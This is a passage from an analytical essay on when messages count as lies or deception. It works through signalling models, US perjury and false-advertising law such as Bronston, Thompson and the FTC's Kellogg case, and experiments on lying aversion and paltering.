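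However, the rest of the signalling sometimes affects the cooperative part. Suppose most letter writers tick "top 10%" for students in the top third, and readers correct for it. One writer wants exactly what her reader wants, but he doesn't know this, so she also has to tick "top 10%" to tell him that a student is in the top third. If we take the content from her letters, the tick means "top third", and the other writers' exaggerations count as true. The mating flash avoids this problem only as long as real mates keep using it as they did before the predators came.

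Some games have no cooperative part. The used-car seller wants to sell the car whatever its condition, so there are no cases in which she and the buyer both want him to know what that condition is. Skyrms and Barrett accept that their proposal then has "nothing to say" about meaning. We could sensibly take the meaning of "good" from conversations between friends about cars, but that would bring back a common language from outside the game.

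Birch (2014), in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, proposes to fill some of these gaps by taking a signal's content to be the information it would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium, one where the signals reveal every state. Skyrms and Barrett think this helps when even cooperative use has become muddled, as when villagers grow blasé about shouts of "wolf". But the nearest separating equilibrium may not be close to how the signals are actually used. In one of their examples, a sender uses one signal for both state 1 and state 2, and either of two other signals for state 3. At the nearest separating equilibrium, one of the two signals used for state 3 may mean state 2, although the sender has never sent it in that state.

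Skyrms and Barrett's proposal is therefore best understood as a literal standard that takes a signal's accepted meaning from its cooperative use, if it has any. The proposal explains why the predator's flash is false, but it does not measure how much the flash distorts the prey's beliefs.

### Two liars in a hundred

Another reader's comment under Davis's post gives an example that is harder for the expectation standard. Of every 100 people, 49 are good and truthful, 49 are bad and truthful, and 2 are bad liars. A man meets one of them at random and wants to befriend her if she is more likely than not to be good. He asks her. Of the 51 people who would say "I am good", 49 are telling the truth, so he now thinks she is good with probability

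49/51 ≈ 96%

He befriends her, and she turns out to be one of the two liars. He knew exactly how many liars there were and drew the right conclusion from her answer. But before he asked, he thought there was a 49% chance that she was good and would have kept away. Her lie changed his mind and got her what she wanted.

She lied by the literal standard, and she deceived him by Sobel's definition, because "I am bad" would have told him the truth. She didn't deceive him under Eilat and Neeman's definition if his expectation is simply an accurate forecast. We can treat whether the sender is a liar as the result of her private lottery. The man expects 2 of the 51 bad people to say "I am good". She is one of those two, so she should have given him a belief of 96%.

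Suppose that one of the 49 truthful bad people lies to him once. She is as bad as the habitual liar, says the same words, and leaves him with the same 96%. Yet her deception measures 0.96, because he should have heard "I am bad", while the habitual liar's measures zero, which means that lying habitually excuses the lie.

The measured deception also changes abruptly with what the man knows. If he had never heard of liars, he would have been certain that the woman was good, and her deception would have measured 1. Learning that 2% of people lie lowers his belief only to 96%, but it lowers the measured deception to zero.

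The woman's "I am good" misleads the man about whether she is good. One could object, as the comment anticipates, that it really means "I am either good or a bad liar", and on that reading it even raises the probability that she is a liar, from 2% to 3.9%. This is correct, but as with the fireflies' "mate or predator", the man wants to know which of the two she is.

A reply under the post suggests that if people behave strategically, all the bad people will lie. Then everyone says "I am good", the man learns nothing, and he keeps away. The original commenter answers that some bad people may still object to lying. Eilat and Neeman would find this hard to reject, since their model depends on senders who want something from the receiver but mind deceiving him. Even if 40 of the 51 bad people lied, "I am good" would still be true 55% of the time, and the man would still befriend anyone who said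 it.

### Predicting the truth and being entitled to it

Defenders of the expectation standard can distinguish what the listener expects from what he predicts. A teacher can expect every pupil to hand in homework while predicting that two of them won't. Eilat and Neeman's wording suggests this sense of "expect", since they refer to the message the sender was "supposed to send" and the belief that "should have been induced". It also fits their reading of an equilibrium as a social norm. If the norm is to answer truthfully, the habitual liar breaks it as much as the honest person who lies once. Both should have left the man certain that they were bad but left him 96% sure that they were good, so both deceive him by 0.96.

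This gives the right verdict, but it changes the standard. In Eilat and Neeman's formula, one strategy determines both how the receiver interprets a message and which message the sender should have sent. That works in their equilibria, where nobody departs from the norm. With the rare liars, we need two strategies. One is how people actually answer, liars included, which gives the 96%. The other is the rule that the liars break, which gives the belief the receiver should have had.

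Equilibrium expectations are then not enough to determine who deceives whom, and someone also has to specify the norm. If the norm requires complete truthfulness, the verdict on the rare liars is the same as Sobel's. Eilat and Neeman then disagree with Sobel about whether a norm can allow a speaker to leave the listener with a less accurate belief than the speaker could have given.

A falsehood that everyone expects can plausibly deceive in some cases. Poker players agree to a game with bluffing in it, and a householder might agree to the percentages in Martínez's compromise. Sobel's definition counts some of the resulting messages as deceptive, although nobody involved has a complaint. A standard based on accepted norms explains the lack of complaint, but it has no obvious application to fireflies, which can't accept norms. We would have to judge them either by the forecast, under which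 the adapted predator does not deceive, or by a meaning drawn from cooperative use, under which it does.

The difference between predicting a practice and accepting it matters a great deal to Carr's argument. According to *Albert Carr “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”*, a university outline of the article, he claimed that many or most business people regard such practices as permissible, and that anyone who refuses to use them is at a serious disadvantage. Even if both claims are true, they are evidence of what sellers accept, and their customers may only have learned what to predict. In the town where all the sellers started calling half their bad cars good, buyers who still think they are owed the truth are deceived whenever they buy one of those cars, however well they know the odds.

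It can be hard to tell whether someone has accepted a practice or merely put up with it. A poker player who dislikes bluffing can leave the table, but when Carson went to that showroom, he and his wife needed a car within a week, and the salesmen could see that.

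## Which listener sets the standard: naive audiences, reasonable consumers and the law

Carson knew how car salesmen behave, but the next customer may not. If the salesmen act the same way with her, she may come away with a different belief. Most of the models so far have a single receiver who understands the sender's strategy. When listeners differ, anyone who judges a speaker by the accuracy or expectation standard has to decide whose beliefs count.

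### One forecast for two kinds of investor

*Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) studies a sender whose audience is partly credulous. Suppose a share is worth $50, and an analyst wants investors to value it at $52 on average. One investor in five believes whatever figure she publishes, and the others know her strategy.

In equilibrium, she forecasts $60. The experienced investors know that she always adds $10, so they value the share at $50, while the credulous ones value it at $60. The average is 0.8 × $50 + 0.2 × $60 = $52, as she wanted. She has no reason to moderate her claim, because if she forecast $55, the experienced investors would still subtract $10 and the average would fall to $47.

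In general she exaggerates by b/s, where b is how far she wants to raise the average and s is the credulous share of the audience.

| Credulous investors | Forecast | Experienced investors' value | Credulous investors' value | Average squared error, all investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $54 | $50 | $54 | 8 |
| 20% | $60 | $50 | $60 | 20 |
| 5% | $90 | $50 | $90 | 80 |

When fewer investors are credulous, each one makes a bigger mistake, because the analyst needs each one to raise the average by more. The last row is hard to take literally, since even a trusting investor might doubt a figure of $90. Kartik and colleagues also allow for listeners who discount the figure, but not by enough. Their result depends on the scale having no upper limit, which is true of share prices but usually not of letters of recommendation.

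The $60 forecast is a lie by the literal standard, whoever reads it, but by the accuracy standard it deceives the credulous investors and informs the experienced ones. An honest forecast of $50 would inform the credulous investors but deceive the experienced ones, who would take it to mean $40. Sobel's proof that a sender can always avoid deceiving a receiver doesn't help her, because no single public forecast leaves both groups with the right value.

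The expectation standard also gives different results for the two groups of investors. The experienced investors expected her to add $10, and she did, but the credulous investors expected the truth and came to believe a figure that was $10 too high.

Under Kartik and colleagues' definition, nobody deceives anybody in an ordinary equilibrium. They would say that a poker player who can't tell whether his opponent is bluffing has an imprecise belief, but not an incorrect one. Their model therefore contains deception only if some listeners are credulous.

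Credulous listeners also change the case for regulation. Investment banks often employ analysts to write about companies whose business the bank wants, and a "Chinese wall" separates the research from the pursuit of that business. If all investors were experienced, a bank would gain by building the wall voluntarily, because the conflict of interest would only make its research less informative. When some investors are credulous, the bank can profit from the conflict, so it may not build the wall unless the law requires it. Kartik and colleagues argue that such a law would protect credulous investors without affecting the others, who can already decode what the analyst writes.

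### A false invasion plan

A speaker can also lie about what she is going to do. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2001) uses the example of 1944, when the Allies pretended they would invade France at Calais and then landed in Normandy. In Crawford's game, the attacker announces a target and then chooses where to attack, while the defender chooses which place to guard. Attacking an unguarded place gains the attacker, say, 1.4 at Calais, which is easier to reach, and 1 in Normandy. Attacking a guarded place gains nothing, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

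If everyone is fully rational, the announcement carries no information and fools nobody. Crawford therefore adds players who follow simple rules. Suppose they make up the following shares of each side:

- Of every ten attackers, two always name their true target, six always name the wrong one, and two are sophisticated. The eight who follow rules all attack Calais.
- Of every ten defenders, five believe the announcement, two assume the opposite, and three are sophisticated.

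A sophisticated attacker does best by announcing Calais and attacking Normandy. This fools the believers and the sophisticated defenders and gains her 0.8 on average. Announcing Normandy and attacking Calais would fool only the believers and gain her 0.7.

The sophisticated defenders fall for this because guarding Calais gives them the smaller average loss. When they hear "Calais", they know that the attacker is equally likely to be a truth-teller or a sophisticated liar who will attack Normandy. If they guard Normandy, they lose 1.4 at Calais half the time, an average of 0.7. If they guard Calais, they lose 1 in Normandy half the time, an average of 0.5.

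When a sophisticated attacker says "Calais", her announcement therefore leaves a believer certain of the wrong target, a contrarian certain of the right one, and a sophisticated defender undecided. By Sobel's definition she deceives only the believer. She doesn't deceive the sophisticated defender because, if she had said "Normandy", he would have taken her for a habitual liar and ruled out Normandy, the true target. After hearing "Calais", however, he still guards Calais, as the believer does, and is also defeated.

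### Correct on average, wrong today

A listener can be mistaken without believing whatever they are told. *Towards a theory of deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2005) models people who know how others behave on average across many situations but don't distinguish between them. Its example is the belief that someone who looks you in the eye is probably honest.

Suppose half the people you meet are honest and enjoy making eye contact, while the other half are manipulative and slightly dislike it. In 90% of meetings nothing depends on your trust, so manipulative people don't bother with eye contact. In the other 10% they want something from you, so they look you in the eye. Over 1,000 meetings, honest people look you in the eye 500 times and manipulative people 50 times. You correctly conclude that 500/550, or 91%, of the people who look you in the eye are honest.

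But in the 100 meetings that matter, everybody looks you in the eye, and only half of them are honest. If you need to be at least 70% sure of someone before you trust him, you will trust all of them. The trick works as long as no more than about 43% of your meetings are of this kind. Beyond that, manipulative people make eye contact so often that, across all your meetings, fewer than 70% of the people who look you in the eye are honest.

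It is hard to say what this listener "expects" the speaker to do. Her overall figure is right, but she applies it to a situation it doesn't fit. Eilat and Neeman's formula requires a single expected strategy, so the verdict depends on whether we take that strategy from her average or from how people behave in the meetings that matter.

Some evidence suggests that people reason this way. In *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016), each receiver heard twenty messages from one sender, with the fifth worth five times as much as any other. One in five senders was a computer that always told the truth. The rest were people who earned more when the receiver was wrong, and the receivers knew that these people lied about half the time. After four true messages, a receiver who assumes that human senders lie half the time in every round will be 80% sure that the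 sender is a computer, and will give the fifth message a 90% chance of being true.

About 27% of the human senders told the truth four times and then lied in the fifth round. They did better than the other human senders, which shouldn't happen if receivers fully understand what senders are doing. Ettinger and Jehiel could explain the results of most versions of the experiment by assuming that three quarters of the subjects reasoned in this coarse way, but they had more trouble explaining why only 5% of senders used the tactic when the game ended after the important round.

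### The imagined, the actual and the reasonable listener

Suppose the analyst publishes her $60 forecast in a newsletter, thinking that all her subscribers are professionals who will subtract $10. But one subscriber is a retired teacher who takes the figure at face value. Suppose also that a reasonable private investor would allow for some optimism and subtract $5.

The analyst has deceived nobody if we judge her by the readers she has in mind, but she has deceived the teacher by $10 if we judge her by him. If we judge her by the reasonable investor, she has published something that would mislead that investor by $5, whether or not any such person subscribes.

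Sobel judges deception by the speaker's own beliefs about her audience, and accepts that a speaker may then intend to deceive without succeeding. This makes sense if we want to assess her character. We would condemn a swindler even if his victim saw through him, and excuse an analyst who made an honest mistake about her readers. But we would also excuse an analyst who never tried to find out who her readers were. Judging by the actual listener removes that excuse, but it also makes a careful speaker responsible for any misunderstanding, however strange. Using a reasonable listener is a compromise, and somebody has to decide how much that listener knows and how trusting he is.

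### Perjury and false statements

Courts have to choose a standard, and US federal perjury law mostly uses a literal one, which avoids the question of which listener counts. *Bronston v. United States* (1973) concerned the film producer Samuel Bronston's testimony at a bankruptcy hearing about his company. A lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had any. Bronston replied that the company had once had an account in Zurich for about six months. This was also true, but he had held a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years.

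A jury convicted Bronston of perjury, and the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. His answer was true, whatever he wanted the lawyer to believe. The Court held that the lawyer should have noticed that Bronston hadn't answered the question, and asked it again.

Even this rule requires some interpretation. The trial judge had given the jury the example of a person who enters a store fifty times in a day and, when asked how often he went in, says five. In Sobel's terms, "five" is true if its accepted meaning is "at least five" and a lie if it is "exactly five". The Supreme Court doubted that "five" could be even technically true as an answer to a question about a number. So the question can help to fix the literal meaning of the answer, but the questioner's conclusion from the answer does not.

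The same ambiguity came up in *Thompson v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in March 2025. Patrick Thompson, a former Chicago alderman, had taken out three loans from a bank that later failed. The loans totaled $219,000, according to The Federal Docket's *Thompson v. United States (U.S. Supreme Court, March 2025)* (2025), but he told representatives of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which had taken over the debt, that he had borrowed $110,000. One of the loans was for exactly that amount. A jury convicted him under a law against knowingly making "any false statement" to influence the corporation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction, reasoning that the law also covers misleading statements.

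All nine justices disagreed, holding that the law does not make it a crime to say something misleading but not false, according to SCOTUSblog's *Thompson v. United States*. They sent the case back without deciding that Thompson had told the truth. Cadwalader's *Supreme Court Excludes Misleading Statements From False Statement Liability* explains that the lower courts had never settled whether his statements were literally false, because they thought it made no difference. "I borrowed $110,000" is true if it means he took out a loan of that size, but false if it means he borrowed only that much.

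### The reasonable consumer

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising in the United States, considers the effect on the audience when deciding whether an advertiser has been deceptive. Sobel summarises its three conditions: the advertiser must do something that misleads consumers, the FTC must assess its effect on a consumer who acts reasonably, and the misleading act must be material, meaning that it affects what consumers do. An omission can be enough. Sobel gives the example of Machinima, a company that paid people to include Xbox footage in YouTube reviews and asked them not to mention the payments. The FTC had no evidence that any of the reviews were false, but it argued that viewers might have judged the reviews differently if they had known about the money.

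The materiality condition makes the FTC's test narrower than the accuracy standard. Creating a false belief about a cereal's country of origin might not count as deception under the test if no shopper cares where the cereal comes from. Sobel's definition of deception has no such condition.

US law has not always judged advertising by how a reasonable consumer would understand it. In a 1944 case about a face cream called "Rejuvenescence", a federal appeals court said that the law existed to protect "the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous". But in a 1963 case about a swimming aid that the seller called "invisible", the FTC said that an advertiser isn't liable for every foolish misunderstanding, such as the belief a few people might have that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

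Under the FTC's current policy, adopted in 1983, an advertiser can be liable if a claim has two reasonable interpretations and one of them is false, even if most consumers aren't misled. When an ad targets a particular group, such as children or seriously ill people, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would respond. Judged the same way, a letter of recommendation could pass when sent to program directors but fail when sent to the student's grandmother.

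### Puffery in court

The FTC and the courts tolerate puffery, which means boasts so vague or so obviously exaggerated that ordinary consumers don't take them seriously. Pizza Hut sued its competitor Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." In 2000, a federal appeals court held that the slogan alone was puffery, since nobody can measure whether one pizza is better than another. But Papa John's had also run advertisements comparing the two companies' sauce and dough, and the court thought these turned the slogan into a misleading claim of fact. Papa John's still won, because Pizza Hut had not shown that the claim affected what people bought.

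The legal defence of puffery rests on people giving the claim no weight. It is therefore narrower than Sobel's puffery, which covers the letter writer who claims 0.74 for a 0.5 student, an exact figure that her reader uses. The analyst's $60 forecast is also specific, and her experienced readers rely on it completely after subtracting $10. In Kartik's model, people give the claim a great deal of weight once they have corrected it.

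An advertiser can be sued over a slogan even when its literal meaning is absurd. Sobel mentions a lawsuit over the slogan that Red Bull "gives you wings". Nobody expected to fly, but the plaintiffs complained that there was no evidence for the figurative meaning either, and the company settled.

### Measuring who is misled

A company that sues another for false advertising in the United States doesn't usually have to show how consumers understood a claim that is literally false. If the claim is only misleading, the company normally needs evidence of what people took it to mean, usually from a survey.

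A survey that measures whether an advertisement misleads people needs a control group, because some people may already hold the false belief. In *McNeil-PPC v. Pfizer* (2005), a company that sold dental floss sued Pfizer for claiming in advertisements that Listerine mouthwash was as effective as floss against plaque and gum disease. In a survey for the floss company, 50% of the people who saw a commercial took it to mean that they could replace floss with Listerine, but 19% of a control group that had seen no advertising also thought they could. The difference, 31 percentage points, is an estimate of how many viewers got the idea from the commercial. If the two groups started out alike, the commercial persuaded about 38% of the viewers who didn't already believe this. The court ordered Pfizer to stop advertising Listerine this way.

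In practice, researchers decide what to compare a listener's belief with when they choose a control group. People who have seen no advertisement hold something like the prior belief. Sobel rejects the prior as a baseline, and a researcher who agreed with him could instead show the control group a more accurate version of the same advertisement. Suppose a commercial leaves people slightly better informed than they were, but much worse informed than an accurate one would have. A survey with the first kind of control group would find no deception, and a survey with the second kind would find a lot.

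### Frosted Mini-Wheats

In 2009, the FTC settled a case with Kellogg over advertising for a breakfast cereal. In one television advertisement described in the complaint (FTC, 2009), a teacher lost his place. A boy reminded him that the class was on the third paragraph of page 57, that he had been explaining aqueducts, and that his chalk had broken into three pieces. An announcer then said that in a clinical study, children who ate a filling breakfast of Frosted Mini-Wheats "improved their attentiveness by nearly 20 percent".

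Kellogg did have a study. According to the FTC's announcement of the settlement, only about half of the children who ate the cereal in that study showed any improvement, and about one in nine improved by 20% or more, enough to match the advertisement. A different advertisement compared the cereal with no breakfast, and on that comparison the children who ate it were on average just under 11% more attentive.

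Whether the first claim was literally false depends on what "kids" means. If it means "some kids", the claim is true, since about one in nine did improve that much, but the study didn't show that children in general, or the average child, did. The FTC alleged that both claims were false, although its analysis for public comment used the wording "false or misleading" for the first. Sobel, however, reports that the FTC thought the claims misleading but "not literally false".

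Under a rule like the one in Thompson's case, that difference could decide the outcome. It mattered much less for the FTC, which could act on either ground. The FTC also did not need a survey to establish what an express claim about a 20% improvement meant. The claim was very likely material too, since parents who buy cereal for their children presumably care whether it helps the children at school.

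To apply the accuracy standard, we first have to choose which parent to consider. A credulous parent who hears the comparison with no breakfast expects an improvement of nearly 20%, which is about nine points too high. A parent who has learned to halve cereal companies' health claims expects about 10%, which is almost exactly right. If Kellogg had advertised the true figure, she would have expected 5 or 6%. Sobel has the credulous parent in mind. He suggests that Kellogg could have described the evidence completely or talked about something else, and that the harm was that parents bought too much.

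Under the expectation standard, Kellogg would not have been deceptive if parents in general were like the second one, but there is no evidence that they were. In NutraIngredients-USA's *FTC Kellogg censor a warning to industry* (2009), a spokesman for the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, called the claims "laughable on their face". If shoppers had agreed with him, Kellogg could have called the claims puffery. But a precise figure from a clinical study is the sort of claim a reasonable person takes seriously, and most parents had no way to check it.

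Kellogg maintained that its study was valid. It settled without admitting a violation, so no court tested the FTC's account. The settlement required any claim about how its breakfast and snack foods benefit children's thinking to be true and properly supported, and barred Kellogg from misrepresenting studies of these foods. In a reply to a member of the public, FTC (2009) said that the order would last twenty years, with a penalty of up to $16,000 for each violation.

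At about the time the order became final, Kellogg began advertising that Rice Krispies supported children's immunity. The order covered claims about attention and other mental benefits, and in 2010 the FTC got Kellogg to agree to a broader order.

### Protecting speakers and protecting listeners

A literal rule mainly protects speakers. A witness who tells the literal truth can't go to prison for perjury because a jury disagrees with her about what the lawyer must have concluded. A rule based on the audience mainly protects listeners, because a seller can't avoid giving a refund by arguing that it never literally made the claim. It makes sense to use the literal rule for testimony and the audience rule for marketing. A lawyer who gets an evasive answer can ask again, and the judge can make the witness reply, but a parent reading a cereal box can't question the manufacturer. Kellogg also had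 months to choose its words, and at first faced an order to change them rather than a criminal sentence.

This division has exceptions. Literal rules also help listeners because, as Webber argued, they make it worth asking a direct question. The reasonable consumer standard protects the pastry shop as well as its customers. Audience-based rules can also deprive some listeners of useful information. If a true claim misleads a fifth of its readers, the advertiser may have to drop it, although the other four fifths understood it and found it useful.

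It is also unclear what reasonable consumers are supposed to know. Suppose every cereal company doubled its figures and parents learned to halve them. Hardly anyone surveyed would then be misled by "nearly 20 percent". The exaggeration would be lawful if a reasonable consumer is someone who predicts advertisers correctly, but not if he is entitled to accurate figures. Kellogg's settlement fits the second view, because it required the company's claims to be true as well as not misleading.

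A test that counts how many consumers an advertisement misleads may give the least protection to the people who need it most. Courts have accepted surveys in which about 15% of people were misled, but they usually find figures well below 10% unpersuasive. In Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani's model, the analyst exaggerates most when credulous investors are rare. If one investor in twenty is credulous, a survey of the whole market would show only 5% misled by her forecast, but each of them would have valued a $50 share at $90.

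## Experiments on whether people object to false words or to false beliefs

Kartik's letter writer dislikes making a false claim, even when her reader corrects for it. Eilat and Neeman's seller dislikes leaving a buyer with a belief he shouldn't have, whatever words she uses. Experiments can test these assumptions about what people mind, but they have to separate false words from false beliefs, which occur together in an ordinary lie.

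Much of the research starts from a game that Gneezy published in 2005. A sender sees how much two options would pay her and a receiver, who knows nothing about the payoffs. She tells him either "Option A will earn you more money than Option B" or the reverse, and he chooses an option for both of them. Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini (2024), in *Who's the deceiver?*, used the same three sets of payoffs as Gneezy:

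| Version | Option A: sender, receiver | Option B: sender, receiver | Sender's gain from B | Receiver's loss from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 6 | 6, 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5, 15 | 6, 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 5, 15 | 15, 5 | 10 | 10 |

In Gneezy's experiment, option A was always better for the receiver, so recommending B was a lie. Many senders told the truth even though lying was private and profitable. Senders' choices also depended on how much they stood to gain and how much the receiver stood to lose.

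Kartik and Hurkens argue in *Would I Lie To You?* that Gneezy's data fit the hypothesis that some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the outcome, which they consider simpler than supposing that people feel worse about a lie when it does more harm. In version 2, a sender with any generosity may prefer option A, because B would give her one more point and the receiver ten fewer. She then has no reason to lie, so her honesty isn't evidence of how she feels about lying.

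### Telling the truth in the hope of disbelief

Sutter (2009) asked senders in this game which option they expected the receiver to choose. About 30% told the truth and expected the receiver to do the opposite of what they recommended.

Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues give the example of a used-car seller who would make a large profit on a cheap car. She truthfully tells the customer that the car is a lemon and suggests a more expensive one. She hopes he will take this for a sales trick and insist on the cheap car.

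By the literal standard, Sutter's senders are honest, because they said what they knew to be true. But they chose the true message because they thought it would mislead the receiver. If he distrusts the sender, her true message moves his belief away from the truth when a false one would have moved it closer, so she deceives him by Sobel's definition. If he believes her, she informs him despite intending to mislead him. The expectation standard is hard to apply here, because a receiver who doesn't know that his interests conflict with the sender's has little basis for expecting any particular strategy.

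Sutter's method relies on what senders say about their own expectations, and a sender who has just misled someone may not want to admit it. Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues therefore had 593 senders also play a second game, in which the receiver made no choice and the sender's message itself determined the payoffs. A sender who wanted option B had to send the false message to get it. They used the second game to reinterpret what people had done in the first:

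| Message in the first game | What the sender said she expected | Intention by Sutter's method | What the second game suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | He will follow it | Honest | About 25% meant to deceive |
| True | He won't follow it | Deceptive | About 40% were honest pessimists |
| False | He will follow it | Deceptive | Still deceptive |
| False | He won't follow it | Well-meaning | About 70% meant to deceive |

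By this method, 62.5% of the senders aimed to deceive, compared with 49.1% by Sutter's.

The new method can misclassify a sender who is happy to mislead people but won't say anything false. In the first game, she tells the truth and hopes the receiver won't believe her. In the second, she could get the better payoff only by sending a false message, so she tells the truth again. Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues would count her as an honest pessimist, even though she objects only to saying false things. Some of the 40% may be people like her.

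### Lying when there is nobody to mislead

Other experiments remove the receiver. Typically, a participant rolls a die in a cup and reports the number to an experimenter who can't see it, and higher numbers pay more. The experimenter can't tell which participants lied but knows what honest reports would average.

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) pooled ninety papers on experiments of this type, with about forty thousand subjects in forty-seven countries. According to *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026), subjects in these experiments gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If a die paid from $1 for a one to $6 for a six, honest subjects would average $3.50 and subjects who always claimed a six would get $6, so giving up three quarters of the gain would mean average earnings of just over $4.10.

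This supports a cost of lying like the one in Kartik's model, since no receiver makes a worse decision because of the lie. But according to *Mechanism Design with Moral Bidders* (2021), the models that were not ruled out by Abeler and colleagues' tests combine a cost of lying with a desire to look honest. Someone who wants to look honest cares what another person believes about her character, not about the die, and none of the three standards covers that concern.

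Subjects might also think of a false report as stealing from the experimenter. An experiment in Sun and Papadokonstantaki's *Lying Aversion and Vague Communication* makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Subjects saw a random number from 1 to 10 and reported it by clicking boxes on a screen. In one round they could click only one box. In another they could click several, and their pay depended on a number drawn at random from those they clicked. Someone who saw a 4 could click both 4 and 10. This report is true in the same way as "I scored more than 25", and on average it pays as much as claiming a 7.

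For 97 of the 231 subjects, the experimenters could see the number but not which subject had seen it, so no report could mislead them about the number. The share of these subjects who lied fell from 43.3% when they could click only one box to 30.9% when they could click several, but the average report rose from 7.6 to 8.1. People who merely disliked taking unearned money would not have used the extra boxes to take more of it. About one in six subjects lied when they had to be precise but told the truth when they could be vague, which suggests that they minded saying something false.

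The subjects also cared about appearances. When the experimenters couldn't see their numbers, 75% of subjects who gave their real names and kept their cameras on made vague reports, compared with 51% of those who stayed anonymous.

Vanberg (2017), in *Who never tells a lie?*, studied a game in which the sender and the receiver both earn more if the receiver guesses a die roll wrongly. A significant fraction of senders told the truth even though a lie would have done no harm, as in an earlier experiment by Erat and Gneezy. Their truth-telling need not reflect an aversion to false words, because the vast majority of them told Vanberg they expected their partner not to follow the message. If they were right, the truth was also the best way to make him guess wrongly. A receiver who avoids the number he hears is certain to be wrong if that number is the true one, but after a false message he might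 pick the true number by chance. Vanberg then ran two experiments designed to detect a pure aversion to lying and found no evidence of one.

Vanberg's result is hard to reconcile with the evidence from die rolls. False words may bother people mainly when they are taking something from somebody else. If so, the aversion to lying found in experiments without a receiver is real, but it may not apply to a letter writer whose exaggeration helps her reader reach the right estimate.

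### Lies, evasions and silence

*Paltering* (Schauer and Zeckhauser, 2009) uses the word "paltering" for misleading people without saying anything literally false. Its example is a bridge player who says he reached the finals of a world championship, without mentioning that a tenth of the pairs do. Schauer and Zeckhauser think most people would much rather palter than lie, partly because it causes less discomfort and partly because a palterer can claim the listener misunderstood him. Since paltering is also safer, they suspect that it does more harm in total than lying. They set aside inflated letters of recommendation that readers decode, because those readers end up with no false belief.

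In an earlier experiment by Khalmetski, Rockenbach and Werner, senders could tell the truth, lie, or claim not to know. They often claimed ignorance, but on average this paid more than lying, so their choices don't show which they found more uncomfortable. *Deceptive Communication* (Alempaki, Burdea and Read, 2021) avoided this problem by giving each sender only one way to deceive. Its three experiments had 3,615 participants.

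In their game, a wheel with 11 red and 9 blue segments stops at random. The receiver guesses the colour and earns £2 if he is right and £1 if he is wrong. The sender earns £2 if he guesses red and £1 if he guesses blue, whatever the true colour. She can see the colour of 14 of the segments, of which 6 are red and 8 are blue. The other six, five red and one blue, are hidden from her. When she sees a blue segment, she can either say so or use whichever of these alternatives the experimenters have given her:

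- a direct lie, "The segment is RED"
- feigned ignorance, "I don't know the colour of the segment"
- a partial truth, "The segment was more likely to be RED than BLUE"
- silence

In all other cases, the computer sends a message for her. When the segment is hidden and the sender has one of the three evasions available, the computer sends it, so someone who evades can pass for someone who really doesn't know.

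Alempaki and colleagues found that senders deceived least often when doing so required a direct lie. After adjusting for beliefs and background, senders were 13 percentage points more likely to deceive by telling a partial truth than by lying directly, and 12.5 points more likely to deceive by staying silent. Feigning ignorance, which also involves a false statement, was not clearly different from lying directly.

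The most informative comparison is between partial truth and feigned ignorance. Senders expected the partial truth to mislead more receivers, but they were more willing to use it. Someone who minded only false beliefs would have preferred to feign ignorance, so this is evidence that people object to false words. The evidence is limited, because the difference in willingness is significant only after adjusting for how often senders thought others would deceive.

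Some senders could mislead the receiver without false words, simply by saying nothing. Of these, 46% told him the truth, even though they expected to lose money by doing so. They may have disliked deceiving him. But telling the truth also moved a pound from the sender to a receiver who would otherwise have guessed wrongly, so they may have been acting out of generosity, which could also explain the results of Gneezy's game.

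In a second experiment, senders knew that the receiver would later learn whether they had seen the segment. Deception by silence fell from 54% to 45%, and silence was no longer significantly more common than direct lying. Partial truth remained about 11 points more common than direct lying. This supports Schauer and Zeckhauser's view that people like being able to deny a deception, but also suggests that they have other reasons for preferring true statements. The comparison between the two experiments is somewhat uncertain because they took place seven weeks apart with different people.

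In Alempaki and colleagues' third experiment, receivers were about 23 percentage points less likely to guess red after feigned ignorance than after a direct lie, 13 points less likely after a partial truth, and 25 points less likely after silence. They conclude that receivers take messages at face value. But some of the difference would follow from Bayes's rule. If half the senders who see blue deceive, "The segment is RED" would be sent for six red segments and on average four blue ones, so the chance of red is 60%. An evasive message would be sent for five red segments, one hidden blue one and on average four visible blue ones, so the chance is only 50%.

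Bayes's rule can't explain why receivers trusted the partial truth more than silence or feigned ignorance, because the calculation is the same for all three evasions. The partial truth gives receivers no information about the segment beyond what they already knew from the wheel, but it mentions red. So to decide whom such a message deceives, we need to know how people respond to it, and can't assume that they calculate correctly.

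### Lying to avoid deceiving someone

In an experiment reported in *Deception Aversion*, Elmshauser, Friedman and Jo (2025) found that many of their subjects lied to avoid deceiving the receiver, which they would not have done if they cared only about false words. A sender who wants to avoid deceiving a receiver has to consider what he will believe, and experimenters can't observe her expectations. The researchers therefore designed a game in which they could detect an aversion to deceiving from the sender's choices alone, with few assumptions about what she expected. They estimate that 30% of people are averse to deception.

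This is what Kartik's letter writer does when she claims 0.74 so that her reader will infer 0.5, although her motive is different. The finding is strong evidence against the view that people mind only false words. They may still dislike lying but think it better than misleading someone.

Lim, in *The Anatomy of Honesty*, describes another experiment that separates aversion to false words from aversion to manipulating beliefs. Senders build a reputation in two situations. In one, the equilibrium involves lying without deception, so someone who minds only false words should be reluctant to follow it. In the other, the equilibrium involves deception without lying, so someone who minds only manipulating beliefs should be reluctant.

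### What people call lying and deceiving

Sobel cites an experiment by Coleman and Kay in support of his definition of a lie. Whether a statement was false mattered less to the participants than what the speaker believed or intended, and most said the speaker had lied even when the statement was true. But the stories were not closely matched, and the participants knew what the study was about, so the experiment can't establish exactly how much each factor matters.

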